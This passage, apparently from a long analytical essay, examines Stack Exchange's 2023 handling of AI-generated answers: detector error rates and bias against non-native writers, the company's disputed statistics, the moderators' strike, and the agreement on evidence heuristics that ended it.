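The first figure, 18 percent, is well below the same detector's 27 percent in the small survey, though just inside the survey's margin of error. Philippe said the company could tolerate at most 1 in 50, and that even this would have meant around 150 wrongful suspensions on Stack Overflow in six months. The last row is based on about ten flagged answers, so it is weak evidence. The company did not report how many AI-written answers the detector would still catch at 0.9975, although Philippe acknowledged that the number could fall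 considerably.

These tests are good evidence that the two detectors were unfit to judge a single forum post. They are weaker evidence about moderators' decisions. One moderator told DevClass that moderators mostly did not rely on detectors because they knew how unreliable the tools were.

One step in Stack Exchange's argument is clearly wrong. The company considered people who check a post with two detectors and act if either flags it, and estimated a "baseline error rate of around 50%". This is about right as a false positive rate. If the 32 percent was an average of the two tools, then Hugging Face's 27 percent implies about 37 percent for ZeroGPT. Adding these two rates and subtracting the 12 percent of human posts that both tools flagged gives 52 percent flagged by at least one.

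The company then restated the figure, "in other words", as meaning that half of the *flagged* posts could be human. That is a false discovery rate, which depends on how many of the tested posts are AI-written. Philippe put the AI share of Stack Overflow's answers in early 2023 at around 2.5 percent, a rough estimate based on how many drafts people saved while writing. If the either-detector method flagged half of all human answers and 90 percent of AI ones, then out of 10,000 random answers it would flag 4,875 by people and 225 by AI, so about 96 percent of the flagged answers would be human. If half of the tested answers were AI-written, only 36 percent of the flagged answers would be human. With these detection rates, the company's 50 percent is correct only when about 36 percent of the tested posts come from AI. It is far too low for random posts and probably too high for posts that already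 look suspicious.

### How many flagged answers are really AI-written

The same arithmetic works for a single detector. If 250 of 10,000 answers (2.5 percent) are AI-written and the detector catches 80 percent of them, it catches 200. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are AI-written, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate.

| False positive rate | Human answers flagged | AI answers flagged | Precision on random answers | Precision if half the answers are AI |
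|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,755 | 200 | 10% | 82% |
| 5% | 488 | 200 | 29% | 94% |
| 2% | 195 | 200 | 51% | 98% |

Even at the error rate the company was willing to discuss, a moderator who acted on every flag would be wrong about half the time.

A catch rate of 80 percent is generous for 2023. *AI for scientific integrity* reports that in a test on answers to university exam questions, GPTZero missed 32 percent of ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI's classifier missed 49 percent. After automatic paraphrasing, they missed 95 and 98 percent. Raising the threshold would also lower the catch rate. If reaching a false positive rate of 2 percent cut the catch rate from 80 to 40 percent, the detector's precision would be 34 percent instead of 51.

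Tarran (2023), in *OpenAI's text classifier won't calm fears about AI-written homework*, calculated how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written. He used OpenAI's own figures, which were that the classifier caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written text. If 5 percent of homework is AI-written, a flagged essay has a 13 percent chance of being AI-written. If 17 percent is, the chance is 37 percent. For the chance to reach 80 percent, 58 percent of the homework would have to be AI-written.

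The last column of the table shows why people could disagree in good faith about whether detectors were useful. Most users checked only answers they already suspected, perhaps because a quiet account had suddenly posted ten in an hour. If half of such answers are AI-written, even the detector that wrongly flags 18 percent of human texts has a precision of 82 percent.

A flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by *t*/*f*, the share of AI texts caught divided by the false positive rate. Here that is 0.80/0.18, or about 4.4. For a random answer, the odds start at 1 to 39, and a flag raises them to about 1 to 9. For a suspicious answer, they start at 1 to 1 and rise to about 4.4 to 1. Most of the confidence in the second case comes from what made the reader suspicious. The statistician Robert Matthews similarly told Tarran that a teacher must already be fairly convinced of a student's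 guilt for the classifier's result to settle the matter.

The 82 percent figure is too high because it is calculated as if the detector and the reader made unrelated mistakes. Readers often suspect an answer because it is smooth, tidy and impersonal, and the detector is likely to react to the same qualities. It will therefore wrongly flag more than 18 percent of the human answers that a reader already suspects. If it flags half of them, the precision drops to 62 percent. A detector is most useful alongside a different kind of evidence, such as how fast an account posts.

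Detectors were no better at measuring the total amount of AI text. In *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), a record of comments on the company's data, one user suggested tracking the average detector score of all new answers weekly. Another, Wrzlprmft, replied that AI answers were too small a share for this to work. A detector that caught 80 percent of AI answers and had a false positive rate of 18 percent would flag 18 percent of answers on a site with no AI answers and 19.6 percent on a site with 2.5 percent AI answers. The company knew its detector's false positive rate only to within 3.4 percentage points, so it could not have told the two sites apart.

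### Writers of English as a second language

An average false positive rate doesn't show whose writing is wrongly flagged. Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5 percent of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

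The 18 essays that all seven detectors wrongly flagged show that using several detectors doesn't rule out a mistake. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, with an average error rate of 61 percent, all seven would have been expected to flag about three essays at most. They seem to share a weakness, which Liang and colleagues think is their reliance on perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, so their words are easier to predict. The essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

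To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The false positive rate fell from 61 to 12 percent, even though an AI had now edited the essays. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose from 5 to 57 percent. Because ChatGPT had edited both sets, labeling the revised essays as AI-written was no longer simply false.

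A cheater could use the same trick. The researchers had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays, and detection rates were as high as 100 percent. After they told ChatGPT to revise the essays once in more literary language, no detector caught more than 13 percent.

The samples were small, as Liang and colleagues say, and the two groups differed in more than their first language. One group wrote practice essays for an exam that rewards a standard structure, and the writers in the other group were about thirteen years old. None of the texts was a forum post. But the rewriting experiment changed only the wording, and the error rate moved strongly in both directions, which is hard to explain by the exam format. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a later systematic review about medical students, also reports the gap, with a median false positive rate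 of 55.7 percent for non-native writers across six experiments and 3.2 percent for native speakers.

People who write in their own language and use a translation program have a similar problem. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, the fourteen tools wrongly flagged an average of 2.4 percent of documents that people had written in English, and 11.1 percent of human-written documents that a program had translated into English. There were only nine documents of each kind, and GPTZero alone flagged three of the English originals and six of the translations. ZeroGPT flagged none of the eighteen, although it was one of the two tools that did so badly on the company's old posts, which suggests that a clean result on essays is a poor guide to how a tool will perform on forum answers.

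Stack Exchange estimated that non-native speakers were a significant majority of participants on some of its largest sites. On 29 May, it presented its moderators with the research on bias, its own tests, and a comparison of suspension rates by country.

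## May and June 2023: Stack Exchange stops most enforcement and moderators dispute its data

Along with this evidence, the company posted an instruction to its moderators in a space that only they and staff can read. In the title, it asked them to stop using AI-text detectors, but in the text it told them to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general.

### Only an admission counts

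The only evidence Stack Exchange accepted was an admission "freely given" by the author. Moderators could not ask for an admission, trick the author into one or apply pressure. An admission might not count if the author had mentioned using ChatGPT only in general, and not for that answer. The company also treated obvious copying as an admission, for example when an answer mentioned ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) or advised the asker to try a forum like Stack Overflow.

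The company ruled out everything else moderators had been using. It rejected detectors because of their error rates. It also rejected a reader's sense of how ChatGPT writes, because it believed users had trained this instinct on the detectors' results. Similar structure across a user's answers didn't count either, since people writing in a second language may rely on the same patterns. Moderators could treat implausibly fast posting as a reason to check the quality of the answers, but not as evidence of AI use.

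Philippe also withdrew the permission to suspend people for 30 days on a first offence. Suspensions shorter than 90 days would stay in place until they expired, and staff would review the longer ones. The company asked moderators who had deleted answers because of a detector to consider restoring them.

Moderators could still suspend people who kept posting poor answers, as long as they gave poor quality as the reason. The ban on AI text stayed in place, but in practice moderators again had to judge answers by quality. They had introduced the ban because checking quality took too long.

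Several users thought the standard was impossibly high. One pointed out that moderators also decide many spam cases by inference. Another asked why an admission should count for less because a moderator had asked for it. A third guessed that the company wanted to protect newcomers from being badgered with accusations. That is a good reason to keep accusations out of public comments, but it doesn't explain why a moderator couldn't ask in a private message.

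### The public version

On 30 May the company published a shorter version on Meta. The two texts differed most on the points that mattered most to moderators.

| | Private text, 29 May | Public text, 30 May |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions for AI text | Stop them in general | Apply "a very strict standard of evidence" first |
| Evidence that counts | Only a free admission, including obvious copying | Not specified |
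| Detectors, writing style, behaviour | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Bias between countries | Figures for individual countries | A suspicion, without figures |

The public wording was technically true, since accepting only admissions is a very strict standard of evidence, but few readers would have guessed that this was the standard. Two moderators replied almost at once that the post did not match their instructions, and one asked how to reconcile them. Another moderator, Machavity, later wrote that staff had enforced the private version.

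On Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* told users that moderators could no longer act on a post for seeming AI-written. In practice, the network now allowed AI-written posts that met its other rules.

The company had some reason to keep the details private, since users who knew that only an admission counted as evidence would also know that staying silent was safe. One commenter who disagreed with the policy still thought that people acting in good faith could reasonably take this position. Another replied that people were already flooding the sites with AI text, whatever the company published. But the company could have announced that it was stopping nearly all suspensions without listing the evidence it would accept.

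Moderators could not publish the private text, so other users saw them protesting against what looked like a request to be careful. One user suspected the company of planning this to discredit the moderators. Nothing in the published documents shows that intention, though the suspicion is understandable. The company had also skipped the moderator review it had promised for new policies, and a user had tried to rule out this kind of private instruction in 2020.

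The company's statement to the press worsened the dispute with moderators. Mad Scientist wrote in *Dear SE, please stop disparaging the moderators in the press* that the company's vice president of community had called the suspensions "unnecessary" and linked them to detectors. The company had told moderators only that it could not be sure the suspensions were correct. Mad Scientist also objected that moderators made each decision by hand, even when a detector had played some part.

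The company published the private text in full on 26 July, acknowledged that the differences had caused confusion, and reserved the right to withhold enforcement guidelines again.

### Why the company thought moderators were making mistakes

On 7 June, after many moderators had gone on strike, Philippe published the company's statistics. They dealt mainly with "frequent answerers", his term for people who had posted three or more answers on Stack Overflow in a given week. In the 16 weeks before the company allowed suspensions for a first AI offence, moderators suspended about 0.4 percent of these people within three weeks. Afterwards the rate rose to about 6.6 percent and stayed there.

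Philippe then asked how many AI answers this suspension rate implied. If all 110 suspended people (about 7 percent of some 1,600 frequent answerers) had used AI and posted exactly three answers each, Stack Overflow should have been receiving at least 330 AI answers a week. The company's own estimate was only 70 to 100, so Philippe concluded that many of the suspended people had probably not used AI.

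The number of AI answers could be lower than 330, because the company had allowed suspensions for a single offence. Somebody who wrote two answers and pasted a third could be suspended. If all 110 people had done that, they would have posted 110 AI answers, close to the top of the company's estimate. In practice, many offenders pasted far more than one answer, which raises the figure. Also, the 6.6 percent covers suspensions for any reason, and people searching for AI text would have found ordinary plagiarism too.

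### Counting AI answers by their drafts

The estimate of 70 to 100 came from drafts of answers. The site automatically saves a draft when somebody stops typing for several seconds, so a person who writes in the answer box usually leaves more drafts than one who pastes in a finished text.

An answer with few drafts was not necessarily pasted from an AI, because many people write their answers in another program or type without pausing. The company therefore looked at the ratio of answers with many drafts to answers with few, and took any rise in the share with few drafts after ChatGPT's release as a measure of pasted AI text.

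Suppose 20 percent of the answers people write themselves have few drafts, and the site gets 21,000 answers a week, about what one user counted for a week in April 2023. Normally 4,200 answers would have few drafts. If 4,300 did one week, the company would estimate that 100 came from AI, but it could not say which 100. An answer picked at random from the 4,300 would have about a 2 percent chance of being AI-written. The company accepted this and said nobody could use the measure to judge a single answer or person.

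An estimate this small is also sensitive to changes in how people write. The weekly gap between 330 and the company's figure is 230 to 260 answers, or a little over 1 percent of the total. If the share of human answers with few drafts had fallen by about that much since 2022, perhaps because people who typed quick one-line answers had left, the gap would disappear. The measure sometimes gave a negative number of AI answers, which Philippe explained as noise around a true value near zero. He allowed for some error, but not enough to make the estimate several times too low.

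Many replies argued that the people pasting AI text had changed their habits. Someone who has been suspended has a good reason to reword the text before posting it, and the site saves a draft at each pause. New users also had to wait thirty minutes between answers, which gave them time to edit. Formatting pasted code could add drafts too. One user pasted a ChatGPT answer into the site and tidied it up, which took three drafts, and guessed that writing the original answer had taken fewer than six. This was one person's experiment, but it shows that draft counts for pasted and hand-written answers can overlap.

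The company's estimate and the suspension rate would agree if 70 to 80 percent of AI answers had been edited enough to look normal, but the published data aren't enough to tell whether they were. The company had checked the measure against others only early on, when AI answers were at their peak. It also reported that the measure had matched the number of actions taken on the site in those early months. If most of those actions were against AI answers, moderators had been removing about the right number at first, and the disagreement came later. The company could have tested whether the measure still worked by looking at drafts of recent answers whose authors had admitted using AI.

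Some users had evidence against the company's estimate. On 17 May, one long-standing user flagged an account that had posted ten answers in ten minutes after almost two years without answering. Two days later, the same user flagged another account for posting ten answers in half an hour after a six-year break. Those twenty answers would be between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the company's estimate for a whole week. The user found both accounts through casual browsing, so the estimate was probably too low, though one person's finds can't show by how much.

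The user admitted to having once wrongly flagged a person's own answers as AI-written. The moderator who handled the flag recognised the mistake and left the answers up.

### Fewer answerers or fewer questions

Philippe worried more about the loss of frequent answerers than about individual mistakes. The number of frequent answerers had fallen by 42 percent since ChatGPT's release, or about 2.4 percent a week, four times as fast as before. He suspected that wrongful suspensions were partly responsible.

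He first tried to rule out a shortage of questions. People were asking fewer questions, but the number per frequent answerer had risen to about 18 a week, so he concluded that there were plenty left to answer. In a reply to Stack Exchange, the user kaya3 showed why this doesn't follow, using the example of a site with 100 questions a day, where fifty casual users answer one each and ten enthusiasts answer five each. The questions drop to 60 a day, and fifteen casual users and five enthusiasts lose interest and leave. The number of questions per enthusiast has then risen from ten to twelve, even though the remaining users still answer all 60.

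Public data also suggest a lack of questions. starball, who later became a moderator, used the network's public database to show that the number of answers per question had stayed close to 0.74 through ChatGPT's release, after drifting down slowly from about 0.8 in 2020. Answers were therefore falling roughly in proportion to questions. On Stack Overflow, the decline in frequent askers had also become about five times steeper, and the decline in frequent answerers about four times steeper. starball misread this as showing that askers were leaving faster. The figures measure how much each decline had sped up, and the number of frequent answerers was still falling faster. But moderators were suspending people over their answers, so suspensions can hardly explain why so many people stopped asking.

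Another reply to Stack Exchange used a simulation to test whether frequent answerers were disappearing faster than answers in general. Its author took two sample weeks:

| | One week in November 2022 | One week in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 33,571 | 21,001 |
| People with three or more answers | 2,399 | 1,360 |

The author then deleted November answers at random until as many were left as in April, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, 1,461 people still had three or more answers. A general fall in answers would therefore account for about 940 of the 1,040 frequent answerers who had disappeared, because someone who goes from three answers to two drops out of the group without leaving the site. Suspensions or the thirty-minute wait could each explain the remaining 100 or so. Two weeks are a small sample. The simulation also takes the general fall in answers as given, so it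 would not show whether suspensions caused part of that fall.

The company also gave a calculation that seemed to connect the two trends. In any week, 32 percent of frequent answerers were regulars, meaning they had also been frequent answerers in at least one of the previous eight weeks. If moderators suspended 7 percent of frequent answerers each week, and regulars at the same rate as the rest, they would remove regulars equal to about 2.2 percent of the group, close to the observed weekly decline of 2.4 percent. But the group was already shrinking by about 0.6 percent a week before ChatGPT, which left only about 1.8 percentage points to explain. Suspended users could also return.

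More importantly, the calculation assumes that moderators suspended people regardless of whether they used AI, which is close to assuming that the suspensions were wrong. And while 32 percent of the people in the group had been frequent answerers in the previous eight weeks, 68 percent had not. Many of the latter may have had new accounts, or old ones that had suddenly become active again, which is what flaggers said they were catching. One user who had submitted more than twenty flags reported that most of the accounts had never answered before or had been inactive for months. The company's press statement described the suspended people as having "little or no prior content contributions". If so, most of them were not the regulars whose loss worried Philippe.

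The company could have settled this by publishing how many suspended users had regularly answered questions before December 2022. Several users asked for such a figure, but the data post did not include one. Outsiders could count questions and answers but could not see who had been suspended or why.

### The country figures

The private instruction compared each country's share of AI suspensions with its share of participation. A figure of 1 would mean the two shares were equal.

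| Country | Suspensions for AI use, relative to participation |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | 3.6 |
| Bangladesh | 2.7 |
| India | 1.75 |
| United States | 0.6 |

The figures for Sweden, Britain and Australia were close to the American one. The company cannot see which users are native English speakers, so it used countries as a stand-in. It concluded that the tools behind the suspensions were biased, but said it did not believe moderators were consciously biased.

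The most common reply was that people in some countries may have pasted more AI text. Stack Exchange had assumed equal use across countries without giving evidence. starball cited the company's 2023 developer survey, in which 83.6 percent of respondents in India used AI tools or planned to, the highest share of any country. That is weak support, since using AI at work is different from pasting its answers into a public site. Others said a high reputation score can help people find a job in some places, which gives them more reason to cheat.

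The company's explanation requires a lot of bias. Suppose people in Pakistan and the United States used AI equally often, and moderators caught them equally often. Correct suspensions in Pakistan could then be no more frequent than all suspensions in the United States, so they could account for at most 0.6 of the 3.6. At least five out of six suspensions of people in Pakistan would have been wrong, and about two out of three for India. Errors on that scale are possible if moderators relied on detectors like those that wrongly flagged most of the TOEFL essays, but they said that they did not. It seems more likely that AI use differed between countries, perhaps with some bias as well.

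Moderators may also have caught some people who pasted AI text more often than others. One user said that perfect grammar was often the first thing to arouse suspicion. A sudden change to flawless prose stands out more if the author's earlier answers were in hesitant English, so moderators might catch a larger share of the second-language writers who pasted AI text, even if every accusation were correct.

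Another user pointed out that people who flag posts usually can't see where an author lives. That doesn't answer the company's claim, because a detector or a reader can be biased against a style of writing without knowing anything about the writer. The moderator Makyen accepted that any real bias would be important, and noted that only the company could match accounts to countries in bulk. The company did not share the raw data, so nobody else could check how many suspensions each figure was based on or how the company had measured participation.

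### Appeals and the test nobody ran

Suspended users can appeal to the company. Philippe wrote that staff could not confirm the moderators' decision in "many" appeals about AI, whereas for years they had almost always been able to confirm other kinds of decisions. He gave no number, but one moderator who had seen the internal figure suggested that it was about two dozen. If the company's estimate of 150 wrongful suspensions meant one suspension in fifty, there were about 7,500 suspensions in six months, and two dozen would be 0.3 percent of them. However, many wrongly suspended people probably leave without appealing.

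Moderators disputed what these appeals showed. One explained that most other suspensions were for abuse or voting fraud, which leave evidence in the site's records that staff can look up. The evidence of AI use is often a made-up function that only an expert would notice, or a pattern across many answers. A Stack Overflow moderator found only three AI cases in which staff had contacted the site's moderators about an appeal. In the first, the author admitted using ChatGPT. In the second, staff agreed that the answers came from ChatGPT. In the third, staff could not confirm AI use but agreed that the author had probably not written each answer for the question it was attached to. Three cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they suggest that staff could have resolved more appeals by asking the moderators involved.

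One Stack Overflow moderator who had handled more than 10,000 AI flags said none of those decisions had involved a detector. Moderators said they looked at how fast an account was posting, whether its style had suddenly changed, and what it had posted before.

Several signs together should work better than one. Suppose that 1 in 40 answers is AI-written, and that each of three signs is five times as common among AI answers as among human ones. An answer with one sign has an 11 percent chance of being AI-written. An answer with all three has a 76 percent chance if the signs are independent, but they probably are not, because smooth prose and a change of style often go together. If the second and third signs each only double the odds, the chance is 34 percent. Real signs could be much stronger evidence than this, since few people write ten careful answers in ten minutes, but nobody had measured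 how strong. As one commenter pointed out, moderators did not know their own false positive rate either.

The company assumed that people could not tell AI answers from human ones accurately enough to moderate the sites. The user NotTheDr01ds proposed testing this by taking 100 questions from before 2020, adding ChatGPT answers to half of them, and asking experienced moderators to find them. In *Timeline for GPT on the platform*, Ryan M suggested improving the test by having moderators judge groups of about three answers by the same user, as they would when looking at an account. Wrzlprmft suggested using human answers that detectors had wrongly flagged, since ordinary ones would be too easy to recognise.

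Such a test could have been small. If moderators had reviewed 150 human accounts and accused none of them, the company could have been 95 percent confident that their false positive rate was below the one in fifty it was willing to discuss. Moderators had offered to take a blind test. According to a reply to Philippe's post, the company turned them down.

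## June to August 2023: the moderators' strike and the agreement that ended it

Moderators began planning a strike on 1 June, three days after the company's private instruction, according to Wu and colleagues' timeline. They talked mostly on Discord, a chat service the company did not control, and at first kept the discussion to themselves.

### A ten-minute note becomes an open letter

The strike letter began as a note that Mithical, a moderator of Literature and two other sites on the network, typed in about ten minutes. It listed the complaints circulating in the Teachers' Lounge, the moderators' private chat room, so that people could agree on what a strike would be about. Others suggested changes until it became an open letter. The organisers could reuse Discord channels and letter-signing software from 2019.

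The note originally covered a second change, which the company had told moderators was network-wide and irrevocable. Moderators could not describe it in public and called it "the second shoe". They said only that it could lead to "unprecedented levels of abuse", DevClass reported. The company postponed the change just before the strike, and Mithical removed it from the letter. The company later said the employee who announced the change had been wrong to call it irreversible.

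On 5 June the organisers published the letter on their own website and posted an announcement on Meta. They accused the company of "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content". They argued that the policy would let false information and plagiarism spread, that it overrode each site's right to make its own rules, and that moderators could not reveal how far their private instructions differed from the public ones. Those who signed would stop raising and handling flags, voting to close or delete posts, working through the review queues and running the volunteers' own bots. Some users also stopped asking, answering and voting. A guide for users of the Astronomy site asked strikers not to upvote spam or damage anything.

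One of the bots was SmokeDetector, which finds spam across the network. Charcoal, the volunteer group that runs it, announced that the bot would stay off until the company dropped the AI policy. In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, Mithical said that spam now often stayed up for half an hour or more, until staff removed it or enough users flagged it for the software to delete it.

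One long-standing user refused to support the strike because a private company owns the sites and may decide how they work. The strikers did not dispute the company's ownership, but they ended their letter by arguing that a company that relies on volunteers for all its moderation cannot keep mistreating them.

### How many moderators stopped

On the first day of the strike, the company described the strikers as "a small number of moderators (11%)". Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines* reported that figure and the company's statement that it stood by its decision. The company soon raised the figure to 22 percent in a statement to IT Brew. The strikers counted 113 of the network's 538 moderators in one report and 127 in another, or 21 and 24 percent. The company's revised figure was close to the strikers' counts, but the two sides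 disagreed about whether the number was small.

In the company's percentage, a moderator of a quiet site counts as much as a moderator of Stack Overflow. Mithical said that the 127 included most or all of the network's most active moderation teams. The moderator Zoe told DevClass that 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 active moderators had stopped work and that the other nine had no chance of keeping up with the flags. A moderator whom Wu and colleagues interviewed thought that a small site could manage for five days without moderators, but that Stack Overflow's queues would fill up immediately.

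Counting signatures also misses people who stopped without signing. On the Mathematics site, seven moderators signed at first and the other active ones only expressed support. Four weeks later, the team reported that no moderator had done more than a handful of things since the strike began. More than 500 flags were waiting, a backlog larger than the moderator who reported it had ever seen. Yet one user replied that nothing outside Meta had shown any sign of a strike, and hoped for fewer moderators in future. One reply proves little, but ordinary readers of a mathematics site could plausibly fail to notice a month without moderators. The damage from unanswered flags comes later, as bad posts stay up and people find them through search engines.

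According to the strikers, the company also removed announcements of the strike from the list of featured posts that appears beside the questions on each site. A moderator of Server Fault put that site's announcement back, and a user noticed that Ask Ubuntu still featured two announcements. By August more than 1,600 people, including former employees, had signed the letter.

### What the strikers demanded

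The strikers' main demand was that moderators be allowed to enforce the bans on AI text again. They also wanted the company to publish its private instruction, discuss major changes with users before making them, and stop misrepresenting its relations with volunteers.

The strikers added a demand about data soon after the strike began. The company normally uploaded a copy of all users' posts, known as a data dump, to the Internet Archive, a free online library, every three months. The June copy did not appear. When users asked why, the chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, said the company had stopped the uploads to keep firms that build language models from misusing the data, DevClass reported. The company planned to resume them once it had "guardrails" in place.

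Users had published their posts under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, with credit. The people Wu and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted that the company might charge AI firms for convenient access, but they objected to cutting off everyone else, including a project that supplies offline copies to prisoners and people in Antarctica. The dumps also give moderators bargaining power, because unhappy users with a full copy could in principle rebuild the sites elsewhere. The company resumed uploading the dumps while the strike was still on.

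Moderators and the company already disagreed about consultation. The agreement that moderators accept gave them thirty days to discuss changes to it, and sixty days' notice. Because it also required them to follow all official policies, some moderators thought a new policy needed the same notice. The company seemed to apply the rule only to changes in the agreement's text, which would have let it impose new duties on moderators without notice.

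### Three negotiators on each side

The company asked for three negotiators on each side. The strikers elected Mithical and two Stack Overflow moderators, Makyen and Cody Gray. Philippe, who had written the disputed policy, represented the company with two colleagues. The negotiators met on a private Discord server. An employee, Yaakov Ellis, and a moderator who had signed the letter were its two administrators, so that neither side controlled it.

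Philippe took over as the company's chief negotiator on 26 June. In a progress report posted the same day, Mithical wrote that the strike had shown the company's representatives that their internal estimates were inaccurate, though they did not yet believe the estimates were as far out as moderators claimed. They would not withdraw the policy for that reason alone. Mithical did not specify which estimates, but the strikers' complaint was about the data the company had published in June, including its figure of 70 to 100 AI answers a week.

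The talks also revealed why staff had so often been unable to confirm a suspension when the user appealed. The company's internal guidance told staff almost never to contact a moderator about a decision, because the company believed that moderators did not want to justify themselves. Moderators had been sending people with complaints to staff, expecting staff to ask the moderators for their reasons.

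Each side objected to how the other spoke about it. Moderators wanted the company not to comment on them to journalists at all. The company thought this unfair because moderators could say what they liked, and Mithical pointed out that one side was a billion-dollar company and the other a group of volunteers. Staff said that moderators attacked them in the Teachers' Lounge. Mithical disputed many of their examples but agreed that moderators had sometimes gone too far.

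The negotiators announced an agreement on 2 August:

| Demand | What the company agreed to |
|---|---|
| Let moderators enforce the AI bans | Moderators may remove a post on one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones |
| Publish the private instruction | It had done so on 26 July |
| Restore the data dumps | Dumps, database search and programs' access stay free for individual users; other terms may apply to companies |
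| Consult before changing policy | Moderators get at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy, and the company must then publish it |
| No more orders in private | Staff cannot order action against users without a public policy behind it |
| Consult before changing software | The company asks for comments before it settles a design |
| Fair statements to the press | A community manager must approve any comment about moderation |

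Seven business days is much shorter than thirty days, but it applies to every binding policy. The company also promised to study how well moderators recognise AI-written text, rigorously enough for the study to be published. Moderators had offered before the strike to let the company test this. Some of the company's staff had already taken the test.

The representatives could not order anyone back to work, so the strikers held polls. Moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, and other users voted 130 to 7. Fewer than half of the moderators who had signed the letter voted, so the unanimous result does not show that all of them agreed. Charcoal decided to switch SmokeDetector back on, and the organisers called off the strike on 7 August.

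### One strong sign or several weak ones

The agreement calls the signs of AI authorship heuristics. A strong heuristic is an almost definite sign that does not occur in posts people write themselves. A weak heuristic is common in AI text but can also appear in posts people write themselves. Moderators may act on one strong heuristic or several weak ones. A third group of signs may justify a closer look at a post but not its deletion.

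Moderators do not have to write down their reasons each time, but if somebody appeals, staff may ask which heuristics the moderator used, and the moderator must be able to answer. When one user worried about the bookkeeping, the moderator Journeyman Geek replied that moderators and staff can still see deleted posts, so it should be easy to go back and look.

Penalties now start with a warning, followed by increasingly long suspensions, whereas in early 2023 moderators could suspend people for 30 days on a first offence. Stack Overflow's moderators had found that many people they punished did not know about the ban, so the company agreed to show a notice to anyone who pastes text into the answer box. Each site can reword the notice or turn it off.

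How strong a "strong heuristic" must be depends on how likely the answer was to be AI-written before the heuristic was applied. Suppose that 1 in 40 answers is AI-written, as the company estimated for early 2023, and that moderators want 98 of every 100 removals to be correct. If their only evidence is a single sign in a randomly chosen answer, that sign must be about 1,900 times as common in AI answers as in human ones. A sign found in half of all AI answers could then appear in at most 1 in 3,800 human answers. If the answer already seems as likely to be AI-written as not, the sign needs to be only 49 times as common in AI answers.

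The company can use its answers from before ChatGPT to test whether a sign in the text is that rare. If the sign appears in none of 11,500 old answers, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one human answer in 3,800 contains it. The test would be less reliable for recent posts, since people who read a lot of chatbot prose may have started to write like chatbots.

Weak heuristics are harder to judge from outside, because the public rule asks for "several" without giving a number.

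The three negotiators on each side agreed on only a short initial list of heuristics, and a working group of moderators, staff and experienced users then took over. When somebody proposes a heuristic, the group defines it and the company's data and research teams help test its accuracy. A community manager must approve it before it joins the official list. One user feared that the company would be slow to approve heuristics that moderators needed. Journeyman Geek, who could read the list, called the heuristics common sense and said that, apart from the length of suspensions, his work was nearly back to what it had been.

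Another user asked why AI text needed special rules when the company trusted moderators to handle spam and abuse without any. The user also pointed out, correctly, that nobody had shown that moderators made more mistakes over AI. But staff had found AI cases harder to confirm on appeal than others, and a written standard at least gives them something to check the decision against.

### Rules that users cannot read

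Stack Exchange left the heuristics blank in the published version of the new policy, as moderators had requested after a vote in their Discord channel. Philippe was willing to publish at least a sample if moderators wanted it, but he advised against it because the list could become "a road map to defeating them".

The standard of evidence, which the May instruction had kept secret, is now public. The company withholds the list of signs, an odd outcome for a strike that began partly over a secret text. The agreement allows it to withhold such details only if publishing them would help people get round a rule and if a public policy explains what kind of criteria exist. The network already treated vote fraud this way, since everyone knows that it is forbidden but few people know what triggers the software that detects it.

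Supporters of secrecy argued that only people enforcing the ban and people trying to evade it need the list. Users can flag a post on suspicion alone, because a moderator makes the decision. One user added that the signs would change as chatbots changed. If the list were part of the policy, every new entry would need official review, and moderators might have to accept their agreement again. That is a good reason to keep the list out of the policy, but the company could still publish it separately.

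A user called markalex wanted the company to publish at least the signs it had rejected, so that people would stop submitting flags based on them. Mithical explained that those signs had not been rejected permanently and might still pass the tests. Someone else thought it could do no harm to publish the obvious signs, such as an answer that opens by saying a language model wrote it. The reply was that this would tell nobody anything new.

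The strongest complaint came the following year, from a user who could not tell whether the secret list was sensible, too strict or too lenient. The user had to trust the company and the moderators, and suspected that the company had tilted the list in its own favor. Someone replied that the list should be balanced because two opposing sides had written it. Members of the working group who are not moderators can also read it. But a user who denies using AI still cannot see the list, so they cannot argue that a sign is unreliable and must rely on a staff member to check the moderator's reasoning.

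Keeping the signs secret makes sense, since people would edit them out. But without revealing the signs, the company could publish how many posts moderators remove each month, how many people appeal and how many win, and how often each class of heuristic wrongly flags an old human answer. The user who complained in 2024 suggested more statistics for this reason.

### After the strike

The company called the new rules an interim policy, to last until the working group recommended a permanent one. It does not seem to have published a permanent policy since. The ban on Stack Overflow, as it stood in July 2026, did not mention heuristics or state what evidence moderators need.

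Flags had piled up during the two months of the strike. On 6 August, about a day after the new policy appeared, Makyen asked people to keep flagging AI answers but warned that moderators might take a considerable time to look at them. In 2024 users were still complaining about the backlog, and some said the new rules held moderators back. Another user disagreed, pointing out that moderators had suspended one of Stack Overflow's highest-scoring members over indirect use of AI and the company had not stepped in. That suspension shows moderators could act in a prominent case, but not how long ordinary flags waited.

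One person looking for a quicker way to remove blatant AI answers asked whether users could report them as rude or abusive, because enough of those flags delete a post without a moderator. The answer was no, since a moderator who never sees the post can't warn its author or notice a repeat offence. In one discussion on Stack Overflow's Meta, people concluded that the heuristics applied only to moderators, so ordinary users with enough reputation to vote for deletion could do so on their own judgment.

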